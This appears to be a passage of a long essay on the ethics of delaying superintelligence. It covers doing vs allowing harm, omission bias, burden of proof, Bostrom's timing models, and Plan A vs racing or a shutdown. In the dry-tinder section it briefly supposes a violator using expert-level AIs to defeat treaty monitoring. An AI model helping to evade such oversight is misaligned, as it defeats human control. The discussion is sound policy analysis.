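The philosopher Philippa Foot described two rescues that illustrate the distinction. In one, rescuers hurry to save five people and have to leave a sixth to die elsewhere. In the other, a man lies trapped on the only road to the five, and the rescuers would have to drive over him. Either way five people live and one dies, but most people accept the first rescue and reject the second. Foot thought it mattered whether we started the sequence of events that kills the victim or allowed it to continue.

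By Foot's test, a company that built a lethal superintelligence would be doing harm, and a government that failed to stop it would be allowing harm. A ban is harder to classify. If a government stops a company from developing a cure for cancer, it doesn't cause the disease, but it blocks a rescuer, which many philosophers would count as doing harm. The distinction therefore gives some support to opponents of a ban.

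In 1989, Warren Quinn drew the line between doing and allowing harm differently. He imagined that you are on a train running on automatic control towards five people who need rescue, and a man is trapped on the track ahead. You could brake, but you let the train continue because you want it to reach the five. Quinn counts this as doing harm, even though you never touch the controls, because you are using the train's movement for your purpose. On his account, a government that lets an AI race continue because it hopes to win would be doing more than allowing any harm that results.

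Other philosophers doubt that the distinction matters as much as people think. On Jonathan Bennett's analysis, you make something happen if most of the other ways you could have moved would have prevented it, and you let it happen if most would not have. It is hard to see why the number of such movements should matter morally. Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that nobody had adequately explained why a person must not do harm even when that would prevent more harm of the same kind. He had also found a flaw in a popular argument against the distinction. Its critics describe a killing and a letting die that are otherwise alike, judge them equally bad, and conclude that the difference never matters. But a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a great difference in another.

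These philosophers were mostly writing about individuals. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argued that the distinction between acts and omissions fails for governments. They started from studies suggesting that each execution in the United States prevented about 18 murders. Other researchers had criticized those studies, so Sunstein and Vermeule asked what would follow if the finding were true. They concluded that a state without the death penalty would then be choosing policies that led to more deaths, and couldn't excuse itself by saying it had merely failed to act.

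They argue that a government always has some policy towards the people it governs. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, it gives the factory a right to pollute. They also imagine an absolute monarch who writes the law of homicide and then, when her subjects kill one another, says that as a private person she is free not to intervene. But her rules already help determine how many people die. Similarly, a state that enforces AI companies' contracts, protects their trade secrets and approves their power stations can't plausibly call itself a bystander.

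Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, accepts that governments cannot avoid acting but thinks this is irrelevant, because Foot's distinction is between doing harm and allowing it, and a person can allow harm by acting, such as by moving out of the way. A state is responsible for executing a prisoner in a different way than it is for failing to deter a murderer. Lee also thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning proves too much. After Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, many states raised theirs, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next decade to the repeal. By Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning, the federal government killed those people, and even an absurdly low speed limit might be a moral duty.

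But Lee doesn't think the distinction between causing harm and allowing it settles the matter for a state either. The distinction seems strongest between strangers and weaker when one party has a duty to protect the other. He imagines a prisoner, Sophie, whose guard will free her five children only if she kills a man who has murdered someone. It is much less obvious that she must refuse than if the children were strangers. Governments owe their citizens protection, so "we only allowed it" is a poor excuse for them too.

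Lee then argues that the duty to protect does not remove the limits on a state's power. People accept the state's monopoly on punishment partly because it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and must not punish anyone more than they deserve. The state must follow these rules even when breaking them would save lives. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, warns that their logic would justify any state injustice expected to save lives on balance. For AI policy, this means that a government is responsible for a catastrophe it could have prevented, but an expected net benefit doesn't justify every means of preventing one.

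### A preference for leaving things alone

Some of the resistance to restrictions may come from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) tested for this bias with an imaginary flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu completely, but its side effects might also kill. Twenty people marked every vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would vaccinate their own child, and every rate at which they would support a law requiring vaccination.

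Anyone who cared only about the child's chance of survival would have vaccinated at any rate below 10. On average, the highest rate people accepted was about 5.5 for their own child and 5.75 for the law. When the deaths came from the vaccine sometimes failing to work rather than from side effects, the averages rose to about 7.1 and 6.8. People tolerated more deaths when the vaccine had not caused them, even though the risk to the child at any given rate was the same.

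Missing information made people more reluctant to vaccinate. In another version, Ritov and Baron said that 100 in every 10,000 children were vulnerable to the side effects but that no test for this was available. The overall risk hadn't changed, and nobody could learn more by waiting, yet 12 of the 20 became less willing to vaccinate and two became more willing. Similarly, officials who hear that nobody can yet reliably test whether an AI is dangerous might want to wait for a test, even if it won't arrive before they have to decide.

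The bias also shows up in real decisions. *Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* (1994) surveyed parents about the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused it for their children or said they would. These parents were more likely to think the vaccine was dangerous, but they were also more likely to show omission bias, even after the researchers controlled for those beliefs.

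Researchers disagree about how general the bias is. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show a bias at all. One weakness of the 1990 experiment is that its scale stopped at 10, so nobody could show a preference for vaccinating at too high a risk, and careless answers could only pull the average down. Ritov and Baron say most of their participants showed no bias, though they think a substantial minority is enough to influence policy. They add that people in positions of responsibility sometimes have the opposite bias, towards acting. This may be true of a minister who wants to look decisive.

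Even a well-established bias would be hard to diagnose in the dispute over AI. Ritov and Baron could identify an error because they had told everyone the death rates, but a person who opposes Plan A may simply have different estimates. People may also disagree about which choice counts as inaction. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, treats building advanced AI as the action. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he says he fears the consequences of action more than those of inaction when a failure would be unrecoverable. A voter with the same instinct who thinks of a treaty as the action might oppose the treaty.

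### The reversal test and the pace of AI

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) designed a test for a related error, preferring an option merely because it is the status quo. In *The Reversal Test*, they applied it to proposals to raise human intelligence. People who think higher intelligence would make the world worse usually think lower intelligence would too, so they believe the present level is about the best available. They should have to explain why, since that would be a coincidence.

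The same test applies to the pace of AI progress. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to slow AI down should say whether it would be good to speed it up. If they think that would be bad too, they need a reason to believe the present pace is close to ideal. That pace came from competition, investment and the supply of chips, not from anyone weighing the benefits against the dangers. Plan A doesn't claim that the present pace is best, and neither do people who want to go faster, so the test has no force against either.

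Bostrom and Ord describe several good answers to their test. One is that evolution may already have tuned the thing in question, such as the size of the human heart. That answer is weaker for the pace of AI development, because markets reward speed and companies don't bear most of the risk they impose on outsiders. A better answer is that the drawbacks of making the change would outweigh its benefits. The United States could be right not to convert to the metric system even if that system is superior. Similarly, someone might think a slower pace would be ideal and still object to the inspections and licences needed to bring it about.

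Bostrom and Ord offer a second version of the test to address such answers. Suppose that poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people use a permanent enhancement to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would want to put it back to stop people from becoming more intelligent, which suggests that the enhancement would have been good even without the poison.

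Suppose a discovery doubles the pace of AI progress, and governments restore today's pace by monitoring data centres. Later the effect wears off, so continuing the monitoring would make progress slower than it is today. An opponent of Plan A who would still keep the monitoring presumably objects only to the trouble of setting it up. One who would end it objects to slower progress or to the monitoring itself. Many opponents would end it at once, so the test doesn't show that they are biased.

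The test is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Plan A would make a large change by delaying superintelligence for ten years. The status quo is also ambiguous, so a person who simply dislikes change could support or oppose Plan A. If the law stays as it is, progress may accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. Plan A would hold progress to roughly the pace of the past couple of decades, but that would take new laws.

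### Trial and error as a policy

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind answers the inaction argument more directly, saying that muddling through is a policy. Societies try things, notice what goes wrong and adjust. He thinks this is still the best approach for AI, except for a few risks such as biosecurity. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued similarly in 1959 that officials usually do better by making small changes to existing policy than by devising a comprehensive plan from first principles.

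According to the long extracts in the AI Futures Project's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Krier doesn't object to preparation, but he thinks a good government strategy keeps many options open and Plan A commits to too many choices in advance. He also thinks detailed stories can make a chain of doubtful assumptions seem coherent. He points out that companies, academics and nonprofits are already developing many of the plan's mechanisms, including outside audits, tests for dangerous abilities and written arguments that a system is safe. His best example of the benefits of continued development is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He says the world would be in a far worse position if it had stopped there, because researchers have since learned far more about AI by building and studying it.

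The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A would allow more muddling through. Under its other scenarios, developers get a few months at most to try different approaches to alignment before they have to trust their AIs. Plan A would give them ten years, and its transparency rules would let academics and the public learn from the results too. The group agrees that halting at GPT-2 would have been a mistake, which is why the plan keeps raising the capability limit until AI is about as powerful as people can still control. The group also notes that nobody can undiscover an algorithm, so a race removes options that a slower pace would preserve.

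Trial and error works when people survive their errors, notice them and have time to correct them. A company can withdraw a faulty app the same afternoon, but nobody can withdraw a virus, which is presumably why Krier makes an exception for biosecurity. The dispute is therefore about whether superintelligence is more like the app or the virus. Krier thinks it is unlikely to arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap. The AI Futures Project expects smooth acceleration over months or years rather than a literal leap. But smooth progress helps only if institutions can keep up. If an intelligence explosion takes one year and a legislature needs two to respond to a warning, the explosion will be over before the legislature can correct any errors.

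The group is less persuasive when it replies that Krier in effect supports Plan D, the unrestrained race. He accepts that the public could demand a lot of transparency from AI companies, and that carefully designed regulation can be desirable. One commenter observed that compulsory transparency would be a very large change at the outset, so a reader could fairly think that the plan fixes too much in advance. A member of the group answered that the central disagreement was whether superintelligence was real. The commenter said that they firmly believed in it and that this belief was central to some of their concerns about the plan, so people can object to Plan A without disputing the forecast.

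### Objecting without an alternative

"Something must be done" is a weak argument for any particular measure. Even if the outcome without a treaty would be terrible, a given treaty could make it worse, for example by driving research into secret military projects.

A critic who shows that a plan would increase the danger therefore has a complete case against it and needn't supply a better one. Requiring an alternative would also be unreasonable, because Plan A comes with more than a dozen supplements, and its length would protect it from criticism if only people with an equally detailed rival could object. Showing only that a plan has serious drawbacks isn't enough, because it can still be better than the default path. Alexander's demand for an alternative is fair in that case, though "leave things as they are" is an acceptable answer from someone prepared to defend the results.

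*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* usefully separates two kinds of objection to the plan it criticizes: that the plan would fail by its own standards, and that it would destroy things the critic cares about. If the plan fails by its own standards, its proponents can't dismiss the objection by asking for another plan. They can answer an objection about values by arguing that the default path would destroy the same things, or more important ones.

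Another reply is that restrictions can be as hard to reverse as technology. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing Kokotajlo's interview, describe the slower decade as a way of "keeping the whole thing reversible", but a commenter on Mowshowitz's post feared that opponents of technology would use a temporary pause to shut down AI progress for good. Restrictions become harder to lift as agencies acquire staff and budgets, companies that have adapted to the rules defend them, and researchers move to other fields. If a pause delays a cure, the deaths of people waiting for it are also irreversible.

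An unnecessary restriction is still more reversible than extinction, because it leaves people who can campaign to lift it. This advantage disappears if the restriction produces a government that no one can remove. Supporters of a restriction therefore can't claim it is reversible unless they can explain who would end it and how.

### Who has to prove what

If both acting and not acting need a defence, we still have to decide which side wins when neither can prove its case. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the burden of proof on the planners. He thinks governments shouldn't make big sacrifices of property rights, or give new institutions much power, without an extremely clear vision of both the risks and the solutions. He doesn't think wanting time to work out what to do is reason enough, and he asks what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos,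 a powerful Anthropic model, safe if AI development had paused in 2023.

Saunders puts the burden of proof on the builders and thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. If the benefits are only 1.1 times the harms, a small mistake in the estimates could reverse the result, so he suggests a margin of perhaps ten to one and an independent review. He ranks types of safety evidence from strongest to weakest, starting with mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, and ending with "vibes". He also thinks that when the risk is catastrophic, it is unacceptable to patch a dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because nobody would know how many similar problems remained.

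Plan A similarly says that companies must explain why their development is safe. The reader who feared a permanent pause called this a version of the European Union's precautionary principle, under which sceptics would never be satisfied, and a reversal of "innocent until proven guilty". The comparison with a criminal trial is weak, because the presumption of innocence protects people from punishment but doesn't entitle them to sell an untested drug or fly an uncertified aircraft. The worry about sceptics is reasonable, though. If nobody says beforehand what evidence would be enough, a duty to show safety can turn into a permanent ban.

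The strong form of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe before going ahead. Cass Sunstein's best-known objection, set out in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that this forbids every option, including inaction. Sunstein and Vermeule mention the pesticide DDT. Banning DDT reduces its risks but may spread malaria, which it helps to control, so a strict believer in precaution could neither permit it nor ban it. The same person would have to forbid both superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, and the treaty against it, because the treaty might lead to tyranny.

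The precautionary principle therefore helps only people who have already decided which risk to look at. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that we have a duty to be cautious about advanced AI because general intelligence has not yet proved its value over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs, for example, have lasted about 1,500 times as long as humans. This is a reason to take care in building AI, but it doesn't show whether a global system of control would be safer. Sunstein still defends special measures against catastrophic risks when nobody can estimate the odds, provided that the measures don't create comparable risks of their own. The two sides disagree about whether measures against AI risk would meet that condition.

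We can treat the burden of proof as a judgement about which mistake is worse. Lee discusses the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The break-even formula for Plan A, *c* / (*B* + *c*), uses the same calculation. With a benefit of 0.40 and a cost of 0.05, adopting the plan unnecessarily is an eighth as bad as lacking it when it is needed, so the threshold is about 11%.

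Saunders's ten-to-one margin is harder to meet. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, the same figures give an expected benefit of 0.20 and an expected harm of 0.025, a ratio of only eight to one. Advocates who would hold AI companies to Saunders's standard should be ready for critics to apply it to their own proposals.

### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between adopting a plan and never adopting it, but a government can also wait. The benefit of keeping the choice open until it knows more is called option value. If superintelligence turns out not to be coming, a government that waited has avoided a needless burden. The risk of waiting is that any warning of superintelligence will come too late for the government to act on it.

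Keep *p* for the chance of superintelligence, *B* for the plan's net benefit and *c* for its cost if it proves unnecessary. Let *q* be the chance that, if superintelligence is coming, the warning arrives too late for the plan to help. Acting now is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Waiting is worth *p*(1 − *q*)*B*, because the government gets the benefit only if the warning is in time, and it never pays for an unnecessary plan. Waiting is therefore better when

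*q* < (1 − *p*)*c* / (*pB*).

With *p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.05 and *B* = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.025 / 0.20, or 12.5%. If the chance of a late warning is 10%, waiting is worth 0.18 and acting now is worth 0.175. If the chance is 20%, waiting is worth 0.16, so the government should act now. The table shows the highest chance of a late warning at which waiting is still better than acting now, with *B* fixed at 0.4.

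| Chance that superintelligence is coming | Cost of an unneeded plan: 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | Waiting always pays |
| 50% | 5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.25% | 3.1% | 12.5% |

The calculation assumes that a government that waits will learn the truth, which favors waiting. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance that events will settle the question, and that otherwise the government adopts the plan later, knowing no more than it does now. The threshold in the main example then halves to 6.25%. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, the threshold is zero, and delay only adds to the risk. The calculation also assumes that a government bears the full losses from an unnecessary plan. If it could cancel the plan as soon as the danger proved false, the losses from acting now would be smaller.

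The value of *q* also depends on what evidence people are waiting for. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw a fast takeoff together with a risk of losing control and a plausible sign that AI would act against society. By then an intelligence explosion might already be under way, so waiting for that evidence implies a high *q*. A government would also have to recognise the warning and act on it. Mowshowitz notes that developers have rushed past many events that people once regarded as obvious warnings.

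Preparation can reduce the chance of being too late without committing anyone to the plan. Suppose that *q* is 20%, so that acting now is better than waiting without preparing. If a government spends 0.005 on preparation and this cuts *q* to 5%, waiting is worth 0.19 − 0.005 = 0.185, which is more than the 0.175 from acting at once. Equipment for monitoring data centres is an obvious thing to prepare, because governments may not have time to develop it if they start only after an unmistakable warning.

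## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of haste

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and the effects of ageing. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, delaying it by ten years would mean about 620 million more deaths, which is more than the population of the European Union. Many other people would stay poor for longer than they had to. Advocates of delay have to explain why the danger from the technology justifies making these people wait, given that many of them will die in the meantime.

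### Surgery for a fatal condition

Kokotajlo compares even his own plan to Russian roulette. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger, thinks this is the wrong comparison, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient is unlikely to die on any given day, but the risk adds up. Surgery might kill them on the operating table or give them many more years in better health.

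Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for another paper and does not claim that this view is correct all things considered.

His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, *L*₀ the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the number they can expect if the launch succeeds. Launching raises the average person's expected remaining life when

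*x* < 1 − *L*₀ / *L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He sets *L*₁ at 1,400 years, the average lifespan if medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. With these values, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

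Bostrom told one critic that calling a 97% risk acceptable on this basis could be highly misleading, since the calculation covers only life expectancy. The calculation also leaves out the option most advocates of delay want, which is to launch later. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a global ban of unlimited length, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

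### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model includes the option of waiting. Each year of delay lets researchers make the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have benefited from it. He sets the yearly chance of death at *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate *r*, people now alive gain the most expected years when the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to

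(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk every year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The formula then gives a risk level of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, and if it starts at 20%, it takes eight months. If it starts at 5%, it is already below that level, so waiting only leads to more deaths.

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour a shorter wait. With a starting risk of 50%, the best choice is to launch at once if researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. If they remove 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years.

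Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts each later year by 3%. He also considers that life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. Finally, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so he adds a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. With risk aversion alone, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. The table shows the best wait in each version if researchers remove 10% of the risk each year.

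| What the model counts | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

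Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and research never reduces it, the best choice in the first version is to launch at once. With discounting, the best choice is never to launch. If life after launch is also assumed to be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

Many readers took the paper as an argument for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström lists it among papers that argue for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". But the model supports something close to Plan A if the plan's supporters are right about the danger. In the earlier illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 55% on the default path and 15% after ten years of Plan A. If the risk falls steadily between those figures and catastrophe means that everyone dies, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is 9.7 years. Discounting raises it to about 11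 years, and making life after the launch twice as good lowers it to about seven. Advocates of Plan A can therefore defend a ten-year delay without appealing to the interests of future generations.

The best wait is much shorter when Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, the system already exists and researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the launch then has about a 26% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" refers to his finding that, when the decision-maker can also speed up the work that leads to the system, it is often best to build it sooner and then pause before launch.

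Plan A also puts its main halt late, once AI can help with alignment. The two proposals differ on how quickly to reach that point and how long researchers would keep making useful progress after reaching it. Bostrom's rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Someone who expects the hard problems to take many years has a reason to reject the 1.3-year pause, even if they accept the rest of his reasoning.

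The 2.5% yearly death rate in his models is also too high for the next few years. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or less than 0.8%, because most people now alive are fairly young. At 0.8%, the best wait in the 50% example rises from 9.4 years to nearly 20, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because people now alive would age during the wait.

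The choice of death rate greatly changes how much a ten-year delay must reduce the risk to increase expected years of life. If the risk starts at 55%, the delay must cut it to below 43% with Bostrom's death rate, but only to about 52% with the actual rate.

Groups within these averages have conflicting interests. People who are old, ill or poor tend to have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them won't live to see a safer one. Bostrom points out that if a society gives extra weight to its worst-off members, as many theories of justice recommend, it should launch sooner. He also rejects the idea that people who have reached 70 have had enough life. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

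### What a count of life-years leaves out

The most obvious omission is future generations, who would never exist if everyone died. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy would still be 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

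In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself gave the best-known argument for putting future people first. He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the universe, so every year of delay loses a great many of them. He nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise total happiness should make technological development as safe as possible, even if that slows it down. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much as a ten-million-year delay.

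The two papers count different people, so they don't contradict each other. But anyone who relies on the 2003 argument has to accept that it could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. One defender of the 2026 paper called such a view "ghastly" because it makes the present population barely matter. The defender also doubted that most people hold it, citing falling birth rates and a survey whose participants did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad.

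People alive now also want things besides more years of life. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said that they want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that AI might help people understand the world. He left the wish for humanity's survival to future work. This is a large gap in his analysis, because many people who accept their own death would be appalled by everyone else's. Another reader added that a launch could have results worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI.

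The surgery comparison is also weak because patients consent to their own operations, whereas a launch would risk the lives of people who would refuse the gamble, including children. One critic illustrated this with a deal that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous. Yet in the simplest model it is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, and if anything it is better, since the survivors could have descendants.

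Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that the deal would leave the survivors and the dead extremely unequal. The first point supports a government that permits a launch more than a company that carries one out, because the company would be doing the harm. But delay also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, such as a cancer patient who would gladly take the gamble but can't opt out of a treaty. Since neither side can claim everyone's consent, somebody has to decide on behalf of people who disagree.

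Finally, medicine might improve without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts could greatly lengthen the best delay. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, the best pause becomes 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

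Plan A's answer to people who are ill or poor depends heavily on AI as capable as top human experts curing diseases and ending poverty during the delay, as it does in the story. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the choice is between a cancer cure in 2035 and "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033". If the story's forecast is right, the delay would lead to far fewer than 620 million deaths. If AI at that level turns out to be much less useful, the plan's supporters will have to defend a delay that leads to most of those 620 million deaths.

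### Why Plan A would not wait much longer

The plan's supporters also think a delay can last too long. Alexander thinks the biggest danger is that the deal falls apart before anyone has used the time well. He notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal with a 7% chance of collapsing each year would have about an even chance of lasting ten years, but less than a 3% chance of lasting 50.

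He ranks the hidden 1.5% of chips second, because a secret project would eventually catch up. He ranks cheaper training third. Governments could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms somewhat, but he thinks stopping it might take measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown.

Other global dangers are a further reason to limit the delay, though the plan's main text leaves them out. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, collapsing birth rates, dysfunctional politics and mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural immune systems might not recognise). He worries little about any of these over the next five years. But as a delay continues, the danger from AI should fall while the total danger from everything else rises, until further delay does more harm than good. He expects that to happen after decades, not centuries.

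*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier model, weighs the same two kinds of danger and finds it surprisingly easy for an AI risk of a few percent to be a rational gamble for humanity. Its rule is to keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If that yearly chance is one in a thousand, waiting a year roughly breaks even when it cuts the AI risk from 10% to 9.9%. Because the rule is based only on humanity's survival, it leaves out the people who die in the meantime and usually allows longer delays than Bostrom's person-affecting models.

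Most of Alexander's reasons concern what people might do during the delay. In the story, these reasons become less pressing in about 2040, when governments give the final say over things like nuclear weapons to AIs they have shown to be trustworthy. He thinks that if those AIs said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time. So 2040 is more a deadline for trustworthy AI than for superintelligence. If researchers missed it, governments would have to choose between launching superintelligence unsafely and relying on an ageing treaty.

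### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the treaty would become more dangerous over time. He imagines people who stop a fire at the gates of their city and then build huge structures from dry wood to help them study it. If they lose control, the fire will spread much faster than it would have before.

Plan A would hold back AI software from about 2030 but let the stock of computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, if the agreement behind the plan collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the plan. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks after a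 collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

Unused software would add to the problem. Under the deal, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. The number of countries and companies with enough chips to start an intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s. Each would have a reason to move first, for fear that another might get superintelligence within a week.

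How much this matters depends on the danger without the plan. If an ordinary intelligence explosion had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it faster could add little risk. But if the default path carried only a 10% risk, and a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion on that path, the plan could create the danger it was meant to prevent. Davidson may also put too much weight on speed. Ten more years of alignment research might make even a fast explosion safer than a slow one in 2030, and whoever started the later explosion might not run it at full speed.

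The proposed remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat to wreck each other's data centres. They would have to detect a violation and act within days, perhaps while the violator used millions of expert-level AIs to defeat the monitoring. They would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the data centres, which by then would mean wrecking most of the physical economy.

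The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also discouraging. A nuclear power holds back because its rival would retaliate. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres would mean losing its own, so it would be tempted to join the race instead of attacking. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and AI would control weapons before anyone had solved alignment.

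Davidson prefers to do the opposite of Plan A at first, banning new chip factories and data centres while slowly improving the software. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. His alternative has two large drawbacks. Software is easier to steal than hardware, so secret projects would benefit from the improvements. The approach may also produce AI that reasons in a form people can't read, whereas very large models could keep reasoning in ordinary language. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he is sympathetic to Plan A despite his objections.

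### Plan A or a shutdown

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Yudkowsky call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. If they are right that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly be lethal, launching one early would save hardly any of the people now dying, so the lives lost to delay are not a reason to hurry.

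Their view also makes Plan A look like a gamble. The plan depends on getting useful alignment research from AIs that nobody fully trusts, and on knowing when that research is good enough. It would also build huge numbers of those AIs and the stockpile of chips, while a shutdown would build neither. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help with the problem. Those people would have to be born and grow up first, so the shutdown would probably last for decades.

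Bostrom's basic model shows why people who all want to prevent extinction can disagree about which plan to support. The table gives the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive, using his death rates and invented risk figures.

| View of the danger | Launch at once | After ten years of Plan A | After a 50-year shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard but solvable in ten years (risk 55%, then 15%, then 5%) | 630 years | 936 years | 410 years |
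| Alignment is far harder (risk 95%, then 80%, then 5%) | 70 years | 227 years | 410 years |

On the first view, a shutdown is worse for people now alive than launching at once, because so many of them would die waiting. On the second view, a shutdown is by far the best option. The model's death rate exaggerates the harm of both delays, but correcting it would not change which plan is best in either row. The choice depends mainly on how much safer ten years of work would make a launch, and on whether a shutdown could last 50 years.

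A shutdown would be harder to sustain than Plan A in some ways. It would not pay people a dividend from rapid growth, so voters might lose patience sooner. Secret projects would also have more time to catch up while legitimate research stood still. If the shutdown did hold, it could last too long. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting a little longer. The officials in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so at each deadline they would have personal reasons to put off the launch, even after it had become safe enough for everyone else.

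Soares values Plan A mainly as a possible step towards a shutdown, but Davidson's point about chips is a reason to try a shutdown first. A shutdown that began in 2035 would have to deal with more than 100 times as many chips as one that began in 2030. If governments started with a shutdown, they could still move to Plan A by allowing more data centres.

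## Answering the charge that a proposal violates a sacred value

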